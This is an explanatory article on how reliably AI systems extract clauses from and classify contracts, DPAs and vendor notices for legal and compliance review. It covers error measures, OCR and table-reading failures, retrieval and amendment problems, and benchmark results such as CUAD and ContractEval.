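# Reliability of AI Extraction and Classification in Legal and Compliance Review

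## What AI contract and compliance review does and how its errors are counted

AI contract and compliance review uses software to read contracts and related legal documents, pull out the terms that matter and decide which documents a person needs to see. Companies use it on documents that arrive in bulk, such as supplier agreements, non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), vendor notices and amendments to contracts they signed years ago. Most current systems run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Much of their output consists of labels. A *routine* item is one that the company can accept under standing rules, without anyone exercising judgment. A *material* item is a clause, change or notice that a competent lawyer or compliance officer would want to decide on personally. The most serious error is labeling a material item "routine", because nobody then reads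 it.

### The paper that arrives, and who used to read it

When a department wants to buy something, the supplier often sends its own contract. In contract intake, a reviewer on the customer's side checks how long the contract runs, how it renews and who pays if something goes wrong. The reviewer works from a *playbook*, the organisation's written rules on which contract terms it accepts, negotiates or refuses. Under a playbook, the reviewer might accept a supplier's liability cap of twelve months' fees, negotiate a lower one and refuse a contract that excludes all liability. If the draft falls outside the rules, the reviewer sends back a *redline*, a marked-up copy with proposed insertions and deletions.

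Contract review continues after signature because amendments can change the terms. The current notice period, for example, may be in a third amendment that replaced a sentence in the first. Vendor notices are even easier to overlook. Many contracts let a supplier change prices, terms or subcontractors by sending a message, and the change takes effect unless the customer objects by a certain date. In an inbox, a notice about moving the customer's data to a new country can look much like one about a new billing address.

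European data protection law adds its own document. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes between a *controller* and a *processor*. The controller "decides the how and why of a data processing operation", according to *Data controller or data processor* by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Commission gives the example of a brewery that hires a payroll company to pay its staff. The brewery, which tells the payroll company when to pay, is the controller, and the payroll company is the processor.

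The controller and the processor must sign a contract, the *data-processing agreement* (DPA). Thomas Helbing's *Processor (Article 4(8) GDPR)* lists its minimum contents, which include the purpose and duration of the processing, the types of data, the controller's power to give instructions, security measures, and what happens to the data at the end. Processors also hire subcontractors, or *subprocessors*, to handle some of the data, and the European Commission says they need the controller's prior written authorisation to do so. Regulators also advise controllers to make sure that the processor tells them about changes in time to object, according to JD Supra's *European Guidance On Data Controller And Processor Relationship Has Takeaways For GDPR*. Companies therefore regularly receive notices about subprocessors.

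Before AI, people did all of this by reading. Microsoft announced a contract tool for Word aimed at in-house counsel, contract managers, paralegals and legal operations staff, who are roughly the people who did this work and still do. Scott Stevenson, who runs the contract software company Spellbook, describes lawyers going through 50-page agreements line by line and copying and pasting between them. He puts the work at ten hours per agreement in Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, a customer case study by the maker of the Claude models. In a December 2025 survey by LegalOn, another vendor, 452 in-house legal professionals reported a lower average of 3.1 hours per contract, according to Policarpio (2026), in *AI Adoption in Contract Review Doubles Year-Over-Year*. Even at the lower figure, a thousand contracts a year would take one lawyer well over a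 year of full-time reading, not counting vendor notices.

### From arrival to approval

Products differ in their details, but a document generally passes through the same chain of steps:

1. Capture. Software turns the incoming file, whether an email, a Word document or a scan, into text.
2. Extraction. The system finds and copies out the passage or value that answers a set question, such as the notice period.
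3. Comparison. It holds the extracted terms against the playbook and, for an amendment or notice, against the terms already in force.
4. Classification. It assigns the item a label from a fixed set, at its simplest "routine" or "material".
5. Routing. It sends the item to a person, or approves and files it.

Legal Agent, a preview feature in Word, covers the middle of this chain. The user uploads a playbook, and the agent rewrites it as a "skill", a set of machine-oriented instructions that groups rules and example clauses by topic. Microsoft's *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)* explains that the agent then reviews the contract one topic at a time. It marks a topic grey if it doesn't apply to the document, green if the document complies, light red if at least one change is needed, and dark red if a whole clause must be added or removed. The agent proposes redlines as tracked changes,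 which the user accepts or dismisses. Because the agent checks the contract against the skill rather than the original playbook, it could mark a topic green even if the contract breaks a rule that was lost in the rewrite. Microsoft therefore asks users to check the skill before the first review.

Vendors' descriptions of routing are often unclear about which documents a lawyer still needs to read. Anthropic's *Legal*, an add-on for Claude, flags clauses green, yellow or red and sorts incoming NDAs into standard approval, counsel review or full review. In the documentation for its open-source legal tools, Anthropic says NDA triage is meant "so only the hard ones hit a lawyer's desk", but also describes every output as a draft for attorney review. If a lawyer must review every output, that includes the NDAs sorted into standard approval, and reading those properly takes up much of the time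 that triage saved.

Some organisations keep that check. At the British law firm Shoosmiths, senior lawyers still sign off the outputs of a tool that compares drafts with the firm's precedents and playbooks and flags deviations, according to LawFuel's *Shoosmiths Launches Microsoft-linked AI Contract Review Platform* (2026). But Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, a November 2026 guide to 49 contract tools, lists approving compliant agreements "without any human involvement" among current capabilities.

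The steps also depend on one another. If the capture step loses a footnote, the extraction step cannot find the term in it, the comparison step cannot flag that term, and the final label is "routine", with reasoning that looks sound. Tyler Alexander, who works on AI reliability at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, writes that in multi-step systems generally, an early error carries forward into a result that still looks coherent (Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*).

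### From keyword rules to language models

The simplest automated review is a keyword rule. For example, a rule might flag every document that contains the word "subprocessor" but miss one that uses "our support partner" instead.

Trained classifiers came next. Lawyers label a set of documents by hand, and a program learns which patterns of words go with which label. The technique developed in e-discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side searches its own files for documents it must hand over. Courts and lawyers comparing methods used the same words for different things, and *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) gave them a common vocabulary. Contract review can use the error measures from e-discovery.

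A language model needs no labelled examples. It takes instructions in ordinary prose, so a company can give it the playbook more or less as written, and it can recognise a subcontractor under another name. This convenience explains much of the switch to language models. A company that receives a few hundred vendor notices a year may never collect enough labelled ones to train a classifier, and would have to start again whenever the playbook changed. Systematic testing came later than the products. Spellbook launched in 2022, while *ContractEval*, which presents itself as the first benchmark of leading models on clause-level contract review, was published in 2025. It tested 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk.

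It is less clear whether language models are also more accurate than classifiers. The law firm Redgrave ran a generative AI tool called aiR and an older classifier-based process over the same 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation, and reported that aiR found far more of the relevant ones. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and found almost no advantage when both methods did the same task. A classifier that learned from 2,000 decisions by junior reviewers did about as well as aiR. It took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparing the documents. Cormack and Grossman published the classifier method themselves in 2016, and the comparison covers only one legal matter and one set of prompts, but it is still a reason not to assume that the newer tool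 misses fewer relevant documents.

### How widely companies use it

Spellbook's agents review about 530,000 contracts a month for 5,000 customers, or roughly a hundred per customer. The monthly total is Spellbook's own figure, as reported by Anthropic, which sells Spellbook the models.

Surveys of AI adoption differ so widely that they cannot be measuring the same thing. FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026) reports that 87% of general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) say their teams use generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. Summarising is the most common use. The Global Legal Post's *Number of legal departments using Gen AI almost doubles in a year* adds that 63% in the same study said their teams were using AI, or experimenting with it, to identify specific contract clauses. But when the contract managers' association WorldCC and the software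 vendor Sirion asked which contract tools organisations had deployed, 16% named AI or machine learning, and 13% had digitised playbooks or tools to help with them (Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse AI?* (2026)). That survey had 170 respondents and ran from February to April 2026, according to City AM's *New Sirion and WorldCC Research Reveals Most Enterprises Still Lack a Trusted Contract System of Record*.

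A second LegalOn survey, from the summer of 2026, helps reconcile the two. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Embraces AI…And Does Little With It* (2026) reports that 92% of in-house teams used AI, but 54.9% were still trying out prompts and tools without shared standards. Only 8.8% had reached the stage of grounding the AI in their own playbooks and policies, and only 2.0%, or two respondents, had full support from intake and triage through to monitoring after signature. WorldCC's *AI in contracting 2026* (2026) similarly finds that current use clusters around "safe space" tasks such as summaries and extracting basic contract data.

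Lawyers now commonly ask chatbots about clauses, but few companies yet have a system that sorts incoming documents by itself. Policarpio reports that 78% of respondents in LegalOn's December survey were comfortable letting an AI agent do the first pass of contract review under a lawyer's supervision. Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell such software or from their survey partners, and the samples are small.

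### Misses, false alarms and the measures built on them

A system that sorts items into two piles can go wrong in two ways. It can flag an item that turns out to be harmless, which is a *false alarm*. Or it can mark a material item routine, or fail to find it at all, which is a *miss*. (Statisticians say false positive and false negative.)

The Redgrave data give real numbers for both. A subject matter expert independently read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them relevant to the case. "Relevant" here plays the part that "material" plays in contract review. Cormack and Grossman report aiR's results on the sample as percentages, and the counts follow from them:

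| | Expert: relevant | Expert: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 64 (correct flags) | 160 (false alarms) |
| System passes it over | 9 (misses) | 767 (correctly passed over) |

Four measures come out of this table.

- *Recall* is the share of all material items that the system flags: 64 of 73, or 87.7%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are material: 64 of 224, or 28.6%.
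- *Prevalence* is the share of all incoming items that are material: 73 of 1,000, or 7.3%.
- *Elusion* is the share of items marked routine that are in fact material: 9 of 776, or 1.2%.

(Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, says little when material items are this rare, since a system that flagged nothing would score 92.7%.)

Elusion is the measure a company can estimate most directly. A reviewer reads a random sample of the items the system passed over and counts those it should have flagged. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, the manual of an e-discovery product, describes this test. A low result is easy to misread, because the same elusion can mean good or terrible recall depending on the prevalence of material items. If only 15 items in 1,000 were material and the system marked 900 routine, an elusion of 1.2% would mean about 11 misses, nearly three quarters of the material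 items. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that reviewing an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall.

Raising recall tends to lower precision. In Redgrave's older process, a classifier picked out documents and junior contract lawyers confirmed or rejected them. That process produced 73 false alarms and 26 misses on the same sample. aiR produced 87 more false alarms and 17 fewer misses, or about five needless readings for each additional document found. Five readings are worthwhile to find a clause that could expose a company to a regulator, but not to find a typing error in an address.

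These figures treat the expert's judgment as the truth, but other competent people would have judged differently. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the contract lawyers accepted. Without the contract lawyers' filter, the classifier's recall was 97.2% (though it let through 34,409 of the 45,004 documents), so most of the 26 misses reflect a disagreement between humans. Experts are not fully consistent either. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who judged the same documents twice. Depending on the category, 60% to 81% of the documents that the archivist selected at least once were selected both times. A company therefore has to decide whose definition of "material" to use before it can state its system's recall.

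### Why the two errors are not equal

A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes by reading the clause and seeing that it is harmless. If the system misses a problem, the document is filed as approved, and nobody has a reason to reopen it until a deadline passes, a dispute starts or an auditor asks about it.

Researchers who screen scientific literature with language models face the same imbalance. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) treats a wrongly rejected study as evidence lost, perhaps permanently, while a wrongly included one only wastes effort at the next stage. It also acknowledges that a system that avoids misses by flagging nearly everything is hardly worth running. How many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss depends on the consequences, and the people who bear them should set the ratio.

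The imbalance affects what companies learn about their own systems. Spellbook tracks how many of its suggestions users accept, and Stevenson considers this better than a formal evaluation, according to Anthropic. An acceptance rate reflects false alarms, because lawyers can dismiss them, but it leaves out clauses on which the system made no suggestion. Anthropic's deployment guide, *Claude for the legal industry*, proposes judging a pilot by the time it saves and by how often lawyers keep the AI's draft without a meaningful rewrite, but a tool could do well on both measures while missing a quarter of the material clauses.

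Spellbook's customers noticed missed issues when they repeated reviews, and told the company they felt they had to "run it three or four times to find everything". Spellbook moved its reviews to a stronger model, and one of its checks now runs the same review ten times and scores how consistently the issues come up. This check exposes clauses that the model catches only on some runs, but not those it misses every time.

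### A payroll vendor's notice

In a fictional example, a German retailer uses payroll software from an outside vendor. The retailer is the controller of its employees' data and the vendor is the processor, under their data processing agreement (DPA). The data are on servers in Ireland.

The vendor emails the retailer a "routine administrative update" with two changes. The vendor is adding a subcontractor in India to provide customer support, and the subcontractor will be able to view the data in Ireland. The vendor is also cutting the notice period for future subcontractor changes from 30 days to 10. The retailer's review system receives the email along with that week's other vendor notices and has to label it.

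## Turning scans, tables and amendments into readable text

The review system can read the payroll vendor's email directly because it is already text. But suppose the details are in an attached scan of a signed letter, with a table of subcontractors and their countries and a link to a revised security annex. Before the system can compare any of this with the contract, it has to turn the scan into text, keep each country matched to the right company, and fetch the annex.

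### Reading the characters

Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) matches the shapes on a page to letters and digits. A vision-language model, the kind of program that lets a chatbot answer questions about a picture, processes the whole page and writes out the text word by word. Its output therefore depends partly on which words usually follow one another.

Wrong digits are the most dangerous reading errors because the extracted sentence still looks normal. Suppose a playbook requires suppliers to accept liability of at least €500,000. If the software reads a cap of €300,000 as €800,000, the clause passes. Accuracy scores can also hide such errors. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table with ten wrong cells out of 459 that still scored 98.7 out of 100 on the previous version of the benchmark.

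A new benchmark from researchers at LlamaIndex weighs errors by their consequences. An error is critical if it can mislead a reader, as when the software drops a "not" or swaps the day and month in a date. The researchers tested 44 configurations of document-reading software on 4,317 pages. The top-ranked product, which LlamaIndex sells, made 0.63 critical errors per page. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, made 0.75, and several commercial products made more than two. The test pages include charts and forms that are harder to read than contract prose, but even a tenth of the best rate would leave about three critical errors in a 50-page agreement.

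Some vision-language models also correct text that they should copy. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents, printed them legibly and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. When the inner letters of English words were out of order, neither traditional OCR nor the vision-language model Gemini 3 Flash restored the normal spelling of any word. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, did so for 27% of the altered words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, for 59%. In a contract, such a correction could change a company's unusual name into the more common name of a different company. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines historical Uruguayan documents, warns that good benchmark scores may partly reflect skill at predicting likely words, which is of little help when a word is unclear.

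Poor images make all of this worse. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on three versions of the same 1,475 pages, which include legal contracts. Average scores were 3.3 points out of 100 lower with simulated damage than with clean images, and 11.6 points lower with real phone photos, photographed photocopies and screenshots. The scores also cover mathematical formulas, so they are not error rates for contracts. Because the content was identical in all three versions, the losses come from the images, and a company that has only a scan should ask the vendor for the original file.

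Software should mark unreadable characters as illegible so that the document can be sent to a person, because a plausible guess won't prompt that review. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tested models on degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, where models tend to guess at missing text. They also trained a small model to rely only on what was visible, and it scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on answers free of invented text.

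### The Xerox fault of 2013

A scan can be wrong before any software reads it. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German researcher David Kriesel describes a construction plan whose scan, in July 2013, gave a large room a smaller floor area than the room next to it. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reported that one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13. Text recognition was switched off, so the machine had altered the image itself.

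To save space, the scanner cut each page into small patches, grouped similar ones, and stored one patch from each group to reuse across the page. When the matching was too loose, the scanner replaced a 6 with a sharp 8. In one cost table, 65 became 85, and someone noticed the error only because the costs should have been in ascending order.

Xerox first recommended a higher quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced the fault at that setting too. The company then confirmed an eight-year-old software bug and had to prepare a patch for hundreds of thousands of machines.

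Companies that load old paper contracts into a review system may still hold scans from those machines. Two OCR programs would both return the false 8, because the scan shows a clear 8. A reviewer can find the error only by checking the paper original or another copy, or by noticing that the number makes no sense.

### Columns, footnotes and tables

Software also has to put the text in the right order. If it reads straight across a page with two columns, it joins parts of unrelated sentences. It can also insert a footnote into the middle of a sentence, or separate the footnote from the figure it qualifies. If a contract fixes all fees for three years and a footnote exempts hosting fees, a system that loses the footnote will wrongly report that hosting fees are fixed too.

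*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models on 100 questions that professionals had written about PDFs from their own work. One question asked for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changed one company's date, which removed that company from the list, but most models ignored the footnote. As of July 2026, the best model answered 30.7% of the questions fully correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that at least two leading models failed, so this score is weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary documents. They also found that most failures were a mixture of misreading the page and misunderstanding it, so better text capture alone would not fix them all.

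The most common error in that test was taking a value from the wrong row or column of a table. In the payroll vendor's letter, the country column might shift down by one row. "India" would then appear next to the company that runs the servers, and "Ireland" next to the new support company. Every word would be correct, but the system would place the new subcontractor in the EU and might well mark the notice as routine.

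*TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) tested how accurately programs read the digits in old printed election returns and put the numbers in the right cells. On clean samples, the best open-source program read 99.0% of the digits correctly but put only 83.7% of the numbers in the right cells. Amazon's commercial reader, Textract, placed 99.9% of the numbers correctly on four clean pages. On three poor scans from 1888, it read 76.7% of the digits correctly but placed only one of 1,494 numbers correctly. A list of subcontractors is much simpler than these tables, and the tables on the poor scans had no row labels, but the results show that a high score for reading digits is weak evidence that the numbers are in the right cells.

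### Tracked changes and missing annexes

A Word file stores insertions and deletions separately from the surrounding text. A scan or PDF of a redline usually shows them only as underlining and strikethrough. If the software loses the strikethrough, a deleted clause looks as if it still applies. If it loses the underlining, the reviewer can't tell new terms from old ones.

Doulcet and colleagues tested software on 128 pages with struck-out text and 125 with underlining. Software that ignored the markings would score about 14 out of 100 on strikethrough and 20 on underlining. One commercial product, Extend's Parse, scored 13.9 and 20.0, so it apparently kept almost none of the markings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.7 on strikethrough but only 36.0 on underlining. LlamaIndex's best product scored above 90 on both. A company that receives redlines as PDFs should test its own software on a few of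 them, because a good overall score doesn't guarantee that the software can read the markings.

Annexes can be missing from the file. A contract may make a document on the vendor's website part of the agreement, and a system that reads only the attached file will miss it. The cover letter can look harmless even if the revised security annex drops a promise to encrypt the payroll data. The system has to fetch the linked document and store a dated copy, since the vendor can change the web page later. *ParseBench-2* and *GDP.pdf* both supply the software with the pages it needs, so their scores don't measure this kind of failure.

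### Long files cut into pieces

Many systems split documents into passages, or *chunks*, and build a searchable index of them. For each question, the system retrieves the passages that seem most relevant, and the model answers from those instead of the whole document. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lowers computing costs and makes it possible to search thousands of contracts.

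The search may miss a passage that the answer depends on. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on credit card agreements, using either the full text or eight retrieved passages of up to 900 tokens each (very roughly 700 words). Accuracy was slightly lower with the passages, mainly because they left out conditions, exceptions or related terms in other sections. In a supplier contract, the search might find the liability cap but miss the sentence elsewhere that exempts data breaches from it.

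Retrieval can also pick the wrong contract. A company may have hundreds of agreements based on the same template, and a passage about notice periods often doesn't name the supplier. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) calls this error document-level retrieval mismatch and attributes it to the context lost when software splits a document into passages. Labelling each passage with the parties, date and contract number helps. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes indexing the same document by sentence, paragraph and section, so a search can find both a single figure and the clause around it.

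Some models can now take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, enough for most individual contracts. Giving the model the full contract is therefore the safer choice, though the model can still overlook a clause.

### Which terms are in force

Even a perfect reading of one file can give the wrong terms, because the terms in force are those of the original contract as changed by every later amendment. The contract's order of precedence settles any conflicts.

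Suppose the retailer's original DPA with the payroll vendor required 14 days' notice of new subcontractors, and an amendment two years later raised this to 30. The vendor now wants to cut it to 10. A system that finds only the original DPA would report a reduction of four days, which might be acceptable under a playbook, when the actual reduction is 20 days. A search for "subcontractor" could also miss the amendment, which might consist only of the line "In clause 7.2, replace 'fourteen' with 'thirty'."

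To reconstruct the current contract, someone has to collect the original and all its amendments, confirm that the parties signed them, and apply each change from its effective date. The latest document does not always prevail. For example, a contract may provide that the DPA overrides any order form on data protection, even a newer one.

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes working amendments into a master contract as an added challenge for language models. In the *GDP.pdf* tests, models quoted sections of property deeds that an amendment had replaced. Garre and colleagues report that amendments overriding an earlier line led the best models to make confident false statements "far more often than expected", but they give no separate error rate for amendments.

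To avoid repeating this work for every notice, a company can have a lawyer approve a consolidated version of each important contract, with a record of which document each term came from. The system then compares new notices with that version, and the lawyer updates it whenever the parties sign another amendment.

### Checks on the captured text

The simplest check is to count pages and annexes. If the footer reads "page 3 of 12", the system should have text from 12 pages. If the contract mentions Annexes A to D, the system should have all four. These counts don't depend on the model's understanding of the contract, so they can reveal a missing annex even when the summary looks complete.

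Number and date formats also need checking. In a German contract, "1.500" usually means fifteen hundred, but English-language software may read it as one and a half. The date 03/04/2027 could mean March 4 or April 3, which matters if it is a deadline to object. Contracts often write numbers twice, as in "thirty (30) days", and a mismatch is a good reason to check the original. Counterparties can also hide text in a file so that software reads it but people don't see it.

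In a fee table, the entries should add up to the printed total. Zhou and Snyder use this rule for election returns, and never change a digit to make a sum work. On poor scans of 1888 returns, their system accepted 51 columns, all correct. But when they applied the rule to the output of open-source programs that had badly misread the same pages, it accepted 23 columns, all wrong. The rule also cannot detect when a whole column is under the wrong name. A list of subcontractors' countries has no total, so the system should compare it with the vendor's previous list and query any existing subcontractor that appears to have moved.

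A check that is too lenient can make faulty extractions look reliable. *RaV-IDP* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the captured content and compares it with the original. In a test on 500 tables, 61.2% passed this check, but only 33.4% had the right number of both rows and columns, so at least 27.8% of the tables passed with the wrong number of rows or columns.

For important values, the company can compare two independent readings. Lee and colleagues' findings support pairing traditional OCR with a vision-language model, because only the latter tends to replace odd words with likely ones. Two readers can still make the same mistake. In one of the old election tables, a typist and the software both read a broken 42 as 12, and only the printed total showed that it was 42.

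If any part of a document is missing or unreadable, or if the two readings disagree on an important value, the system should not approve the document automatically. It can still approve others without human review. In a larger test on 2,201 columns of Wisconsin election data, Zhou and Snyder's system accepted 2,042, flagged 118 in which the book's own sums appeared to be wrong, and withheld 41. Official returns confirmed 933 of the 934 accepted totals that the researchers could check. A similar rule for contracts would send the payroll vendor's letter to a person if the link to the security annex didn't work, even if the rest of the letter looked routine.

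## Finding clauses and noticing missing ones

Once the software has captured a document's text, the system works through a list of questions about it. For the payroll vendor's DPA, the questions might cover how much notice the vendor must give of new subcontractors, whether the retailer may audit the vendor, and whether the vendor's liability is capped. For each question, the system either copies out a passage or reports that there is no such clause.

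### How a system finds a clause

The older method uses a *span-finding model*, which marks where an answer starts and ends but cannot write text of its own. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, describes a setup based on one such model, RoBERTa. In this setup the model takes in only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words, so the software cuts the contract into overlapping windows. In each window, the model gives every token one score as the possible start of the answer and another as its possible end. It also gives the window a *null score*, which is high if the window seems to contain no answer. The software then scores each candidate passage:

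passage score = start score + end score − lowest null score of any window

The formula uses the lowest null score because a contract lacks a clause only if every window lacks it. The software returns all passages that score above a cut-off, or "no such clause" if there are none. A company that worries about misses can lower the cut-off, but this produces more false alarms.

A current language model usually receives the question together with the full contract or passages retrieved by a search. An instruction tells it to copy out the relevant sentences or, if there are none, to answer with a set phrase such as "no related clause". The model can combine sentences from different pages in its answer, but it can also change words as it copies. There is usually no cut-off to adjust, so if the model misses too much, the company has to change the instructions or the model and test again.

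### Overlooked, invented and incomplete clauses

Extraction can fail in three ways. The system can overlook a clause. It can report one that isn't there, often by presenting an unrelated passage as the answer. Or it can find the right clause but leave out the condition, exception or cross-reference that determines what the clause means in practice.

Suppose clause 7 of the payroll DPA lets the vendor add subcontractors on 30 days' notice, "subject to clause 14", and clause 14 forbids access to the data from outside the EU without the retailer's written consent. A system that reports only clause 7 would give the correct notice period but omit the consent requirement, so adding the new support company in India would look acceptable if the vendor had given 30 days' notice.

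Which errors go unnoticed depends on the playbook. If the playbook forbids exclusivity clauses, a contract containing one passes when the system overlooks it. If the playbook requires a right to audit the vendor, overlooking the audit clause only causes a false alarm, because the system reports the clause missing and a person looks for it. The dangerous error there is an invented audit clause, which makes the contract appear to comply. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) gives the example of an invented liability cap, which a company might rely on for months. A company should therefore measure overlooked and invented clauses separately, because averaging the two error rates hides the one that matters for a given rule.

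The hardest answer to verify is that a clause is missing. A reviewer can check a quoted passage by turning to the page and reading a few lines, but confirming that a clause is absent means reading the whole contract, including the definitions and annexes. A keyword search helps only if the clause uses the expected words. Having the system show the closest passages, even when it concludes that none qualifies, partly addresses the problem. The reviewer can then judge a few paragraphs instead of the whole contract, although the list will still omit any clause the system didn't notice.

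### The CUAD contracts

Much of the published research on clause extraction uses the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD). It contains 510 commercial contracts of 25 types, ranging from a few pages to over a hundred. *CUAD* (2021), which introduced the dataset, compares looking for relevant clauses to finding "needles in a haystack". Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training marked 13,101 passages, supervised by experienced lawyers.

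CUAD's labels cover 41 types of clause that a lawyer would want to review. Some give simple facts, such as the parties, the expiration date and the governing law. Others restrict competition, commit a customer to minimum purchases or leave a party's liability uncapped. Researchers usually reserve 102 of the contracts for testing. With one question per clause type, that makes 4,182 questions, and 2,938 of them (70%) have no answer in the contract, so CUAD tests whether a system can recognise that a clause is missing.

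The contracts come from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public filing system, so they are agreements that companies had to disclose to investors. A company's everyday supplier contracts may look quite different. None of the 41 questions covers personal data, subcontractors or the country where data are stored, so a high CUAD score is no evidence that a system can read a DPA or a vendor notice. The dataset has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the contracts and labels during training, which would inflate their scores.

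### How an older model handled missing clauses

Tekin took a RoBERTa model that others had trained on CUAD and ran it on the 102 test contracts. For each clause type, Tekin chose the highest cut-off that still found 90% of the labelled passages in 62 other contracts. For 12 types no cut-off achieved this, so Tekin used the lowest one.

On the test contracts, the model found 2,172 of the 2,643 labelled passages, a recall of 82.2%. It also returned 24,272 passages that matched no label, so a reviewer would have had to read about 11 wrong passages for each labelled passage found. Precision was 8.2% counting labels found and 20.3% counting returned passages. The second figure is higher because the model often returned several overlapping versions of a correct passage. The model also gave an answer to 1,335 (45.4%) of the 2,938 questions that had no answer in the contract.

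These averages hide very large differences between clause types:

| Clause type | Test contracts with the clause | Test contracts without it | Labelled passages found | False answers when there is no clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | 83 | 19 | 82.2% | 0.0% |
| Cap on liability | 44 | 58 | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| Minimum commitment | 32 | 70 | 80.7% | 100.0% |
| Change of control | 26 | 76 | 72.6% | 98.7% |
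| Uncapped liability | 13 | 89 | 81.2% | 32.6% |
| Source code escrow | 1 | 101 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For minimum purchase commitments, the model returned at least one passage for every contract, so a reviewer could not use the presence of an answer to tell whether the clause existed. For source code escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a supplier's code, the model never answered. None of the 62 contracts available for setting a cut-off had such a clause, so Tekin had no basis for choosing one. The model therefore gave no false answers, but it missed all five passages in the one contract that had them.

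Long contracts were harder too. Recall was 76.1% for the longest group of contracts and 89.3% for the second-shortest.

Tekin points out that the study covers one older model with one way of setting cut-offs, and that the results don't describe current language models. Setting the cut-offs differently might have produced far fewer false answers. The study is more useful as a warning about evaluation, because a vendor could truthfully advertise the 82.2% and leave out the 45.4%.

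### How language models compare

*ContractEval* put the CUAD test questions to language models in 2025. Each model received the full contract and instructions to act as a junior legal assistant. The 19 models in the test include several that appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning switched on and once with it off. The most relevant measure is the false "no related clause" rate, which shows how often a model gave that answer when the contract did contain a clause. (The paper describes it as a share of all test cases. But only about 30% of the cases contain a clause, so the highest reported rate, 30.6%, only makes sense as a share of those.)

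Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, did best on this measure. Its rate of false "no" answers was zero because it almost never answered "no". Its other scores are among the worst in the test, although *ContractEval* calls the zero rate impressive.

The published scores make it possible to estimate how often each model made the opposite error. F1 and F2 are both averages of precision (P) and recall (R), but F2 gives recall more weight:

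F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

From the two scores, one can solve for P and R and then calculate how many of the questions without an answer received one anyway. The last two columns below are estimates made this way, assuming that the scores pool all questions, as the paper's definitions imply. An answer counts as complete only if it contains the whole labelled passage.

| Model | False "no related clause" | Complete answers when there is a clause | False answers when there is no clause |
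|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | about 69% | about 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | about 62% | about 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | about 71% | about 48% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 30.6% | about 35% | about 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | about 31% | about 84% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely overlooked a clause, but it answered nearly half the questions where the contract had no relevant clause, which was no better than the old RoBERTa model. GPT-4.1 overlooked more clauses but raised far fewer false alarms. The compressed Qwen model, which a company might run on its own computers to keep contracts confidential, raised few false alarms but overlooked almost a third of the clauses. Gemini would have been the safest of the five for a playbook that mostly forbids clauses, but a poor choice for one that mostly requires them.

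Yadav and Gurugubelli found a similar trade-off in newer models. They ran four models over all 510 CUAD contracts, three times each. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that existed and reported a clause in 11.8% of the cases where there was none. The corresponding rates were 4.5% and 19.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 18.0% and 7.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Llama missed the most clauses of the four but had the highest overall accuracy, 89.0%, because most questions were about clauses the contract did not contain.

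At its error rates, GPT-5.2 would overlook one or two clauses in a contract that contains 12 of the 41 clause types, and would report three or four that aren't there. About 5% of its "not present" answers would be wrong, so a reviewer who receives 27 such answers for one contract can expect at least one to be wrong, with nothing to indicate which.

Developers have released stronger models since both tests, and these models may well have lower error rates. But as these results show, a newer model could also reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, so a company that switches models should measure both error rates again.

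### Why the test cannot certify rare clauses

Even a perfect score on CUAD would prove little about uncommon clauses. A test needs contracts that contain a clause to measure recall, and contracts that don't to measure false answers. Tekin counted both groups for each clause type in the 102 test contracts and found that only nine of the 41 types had at least 30 contracts in each group. Another 27 types had too few contracts with the clause, and the remaining five had too few without it. For example, every contract names the parties, so the test can't show what a model does when the names are missing.

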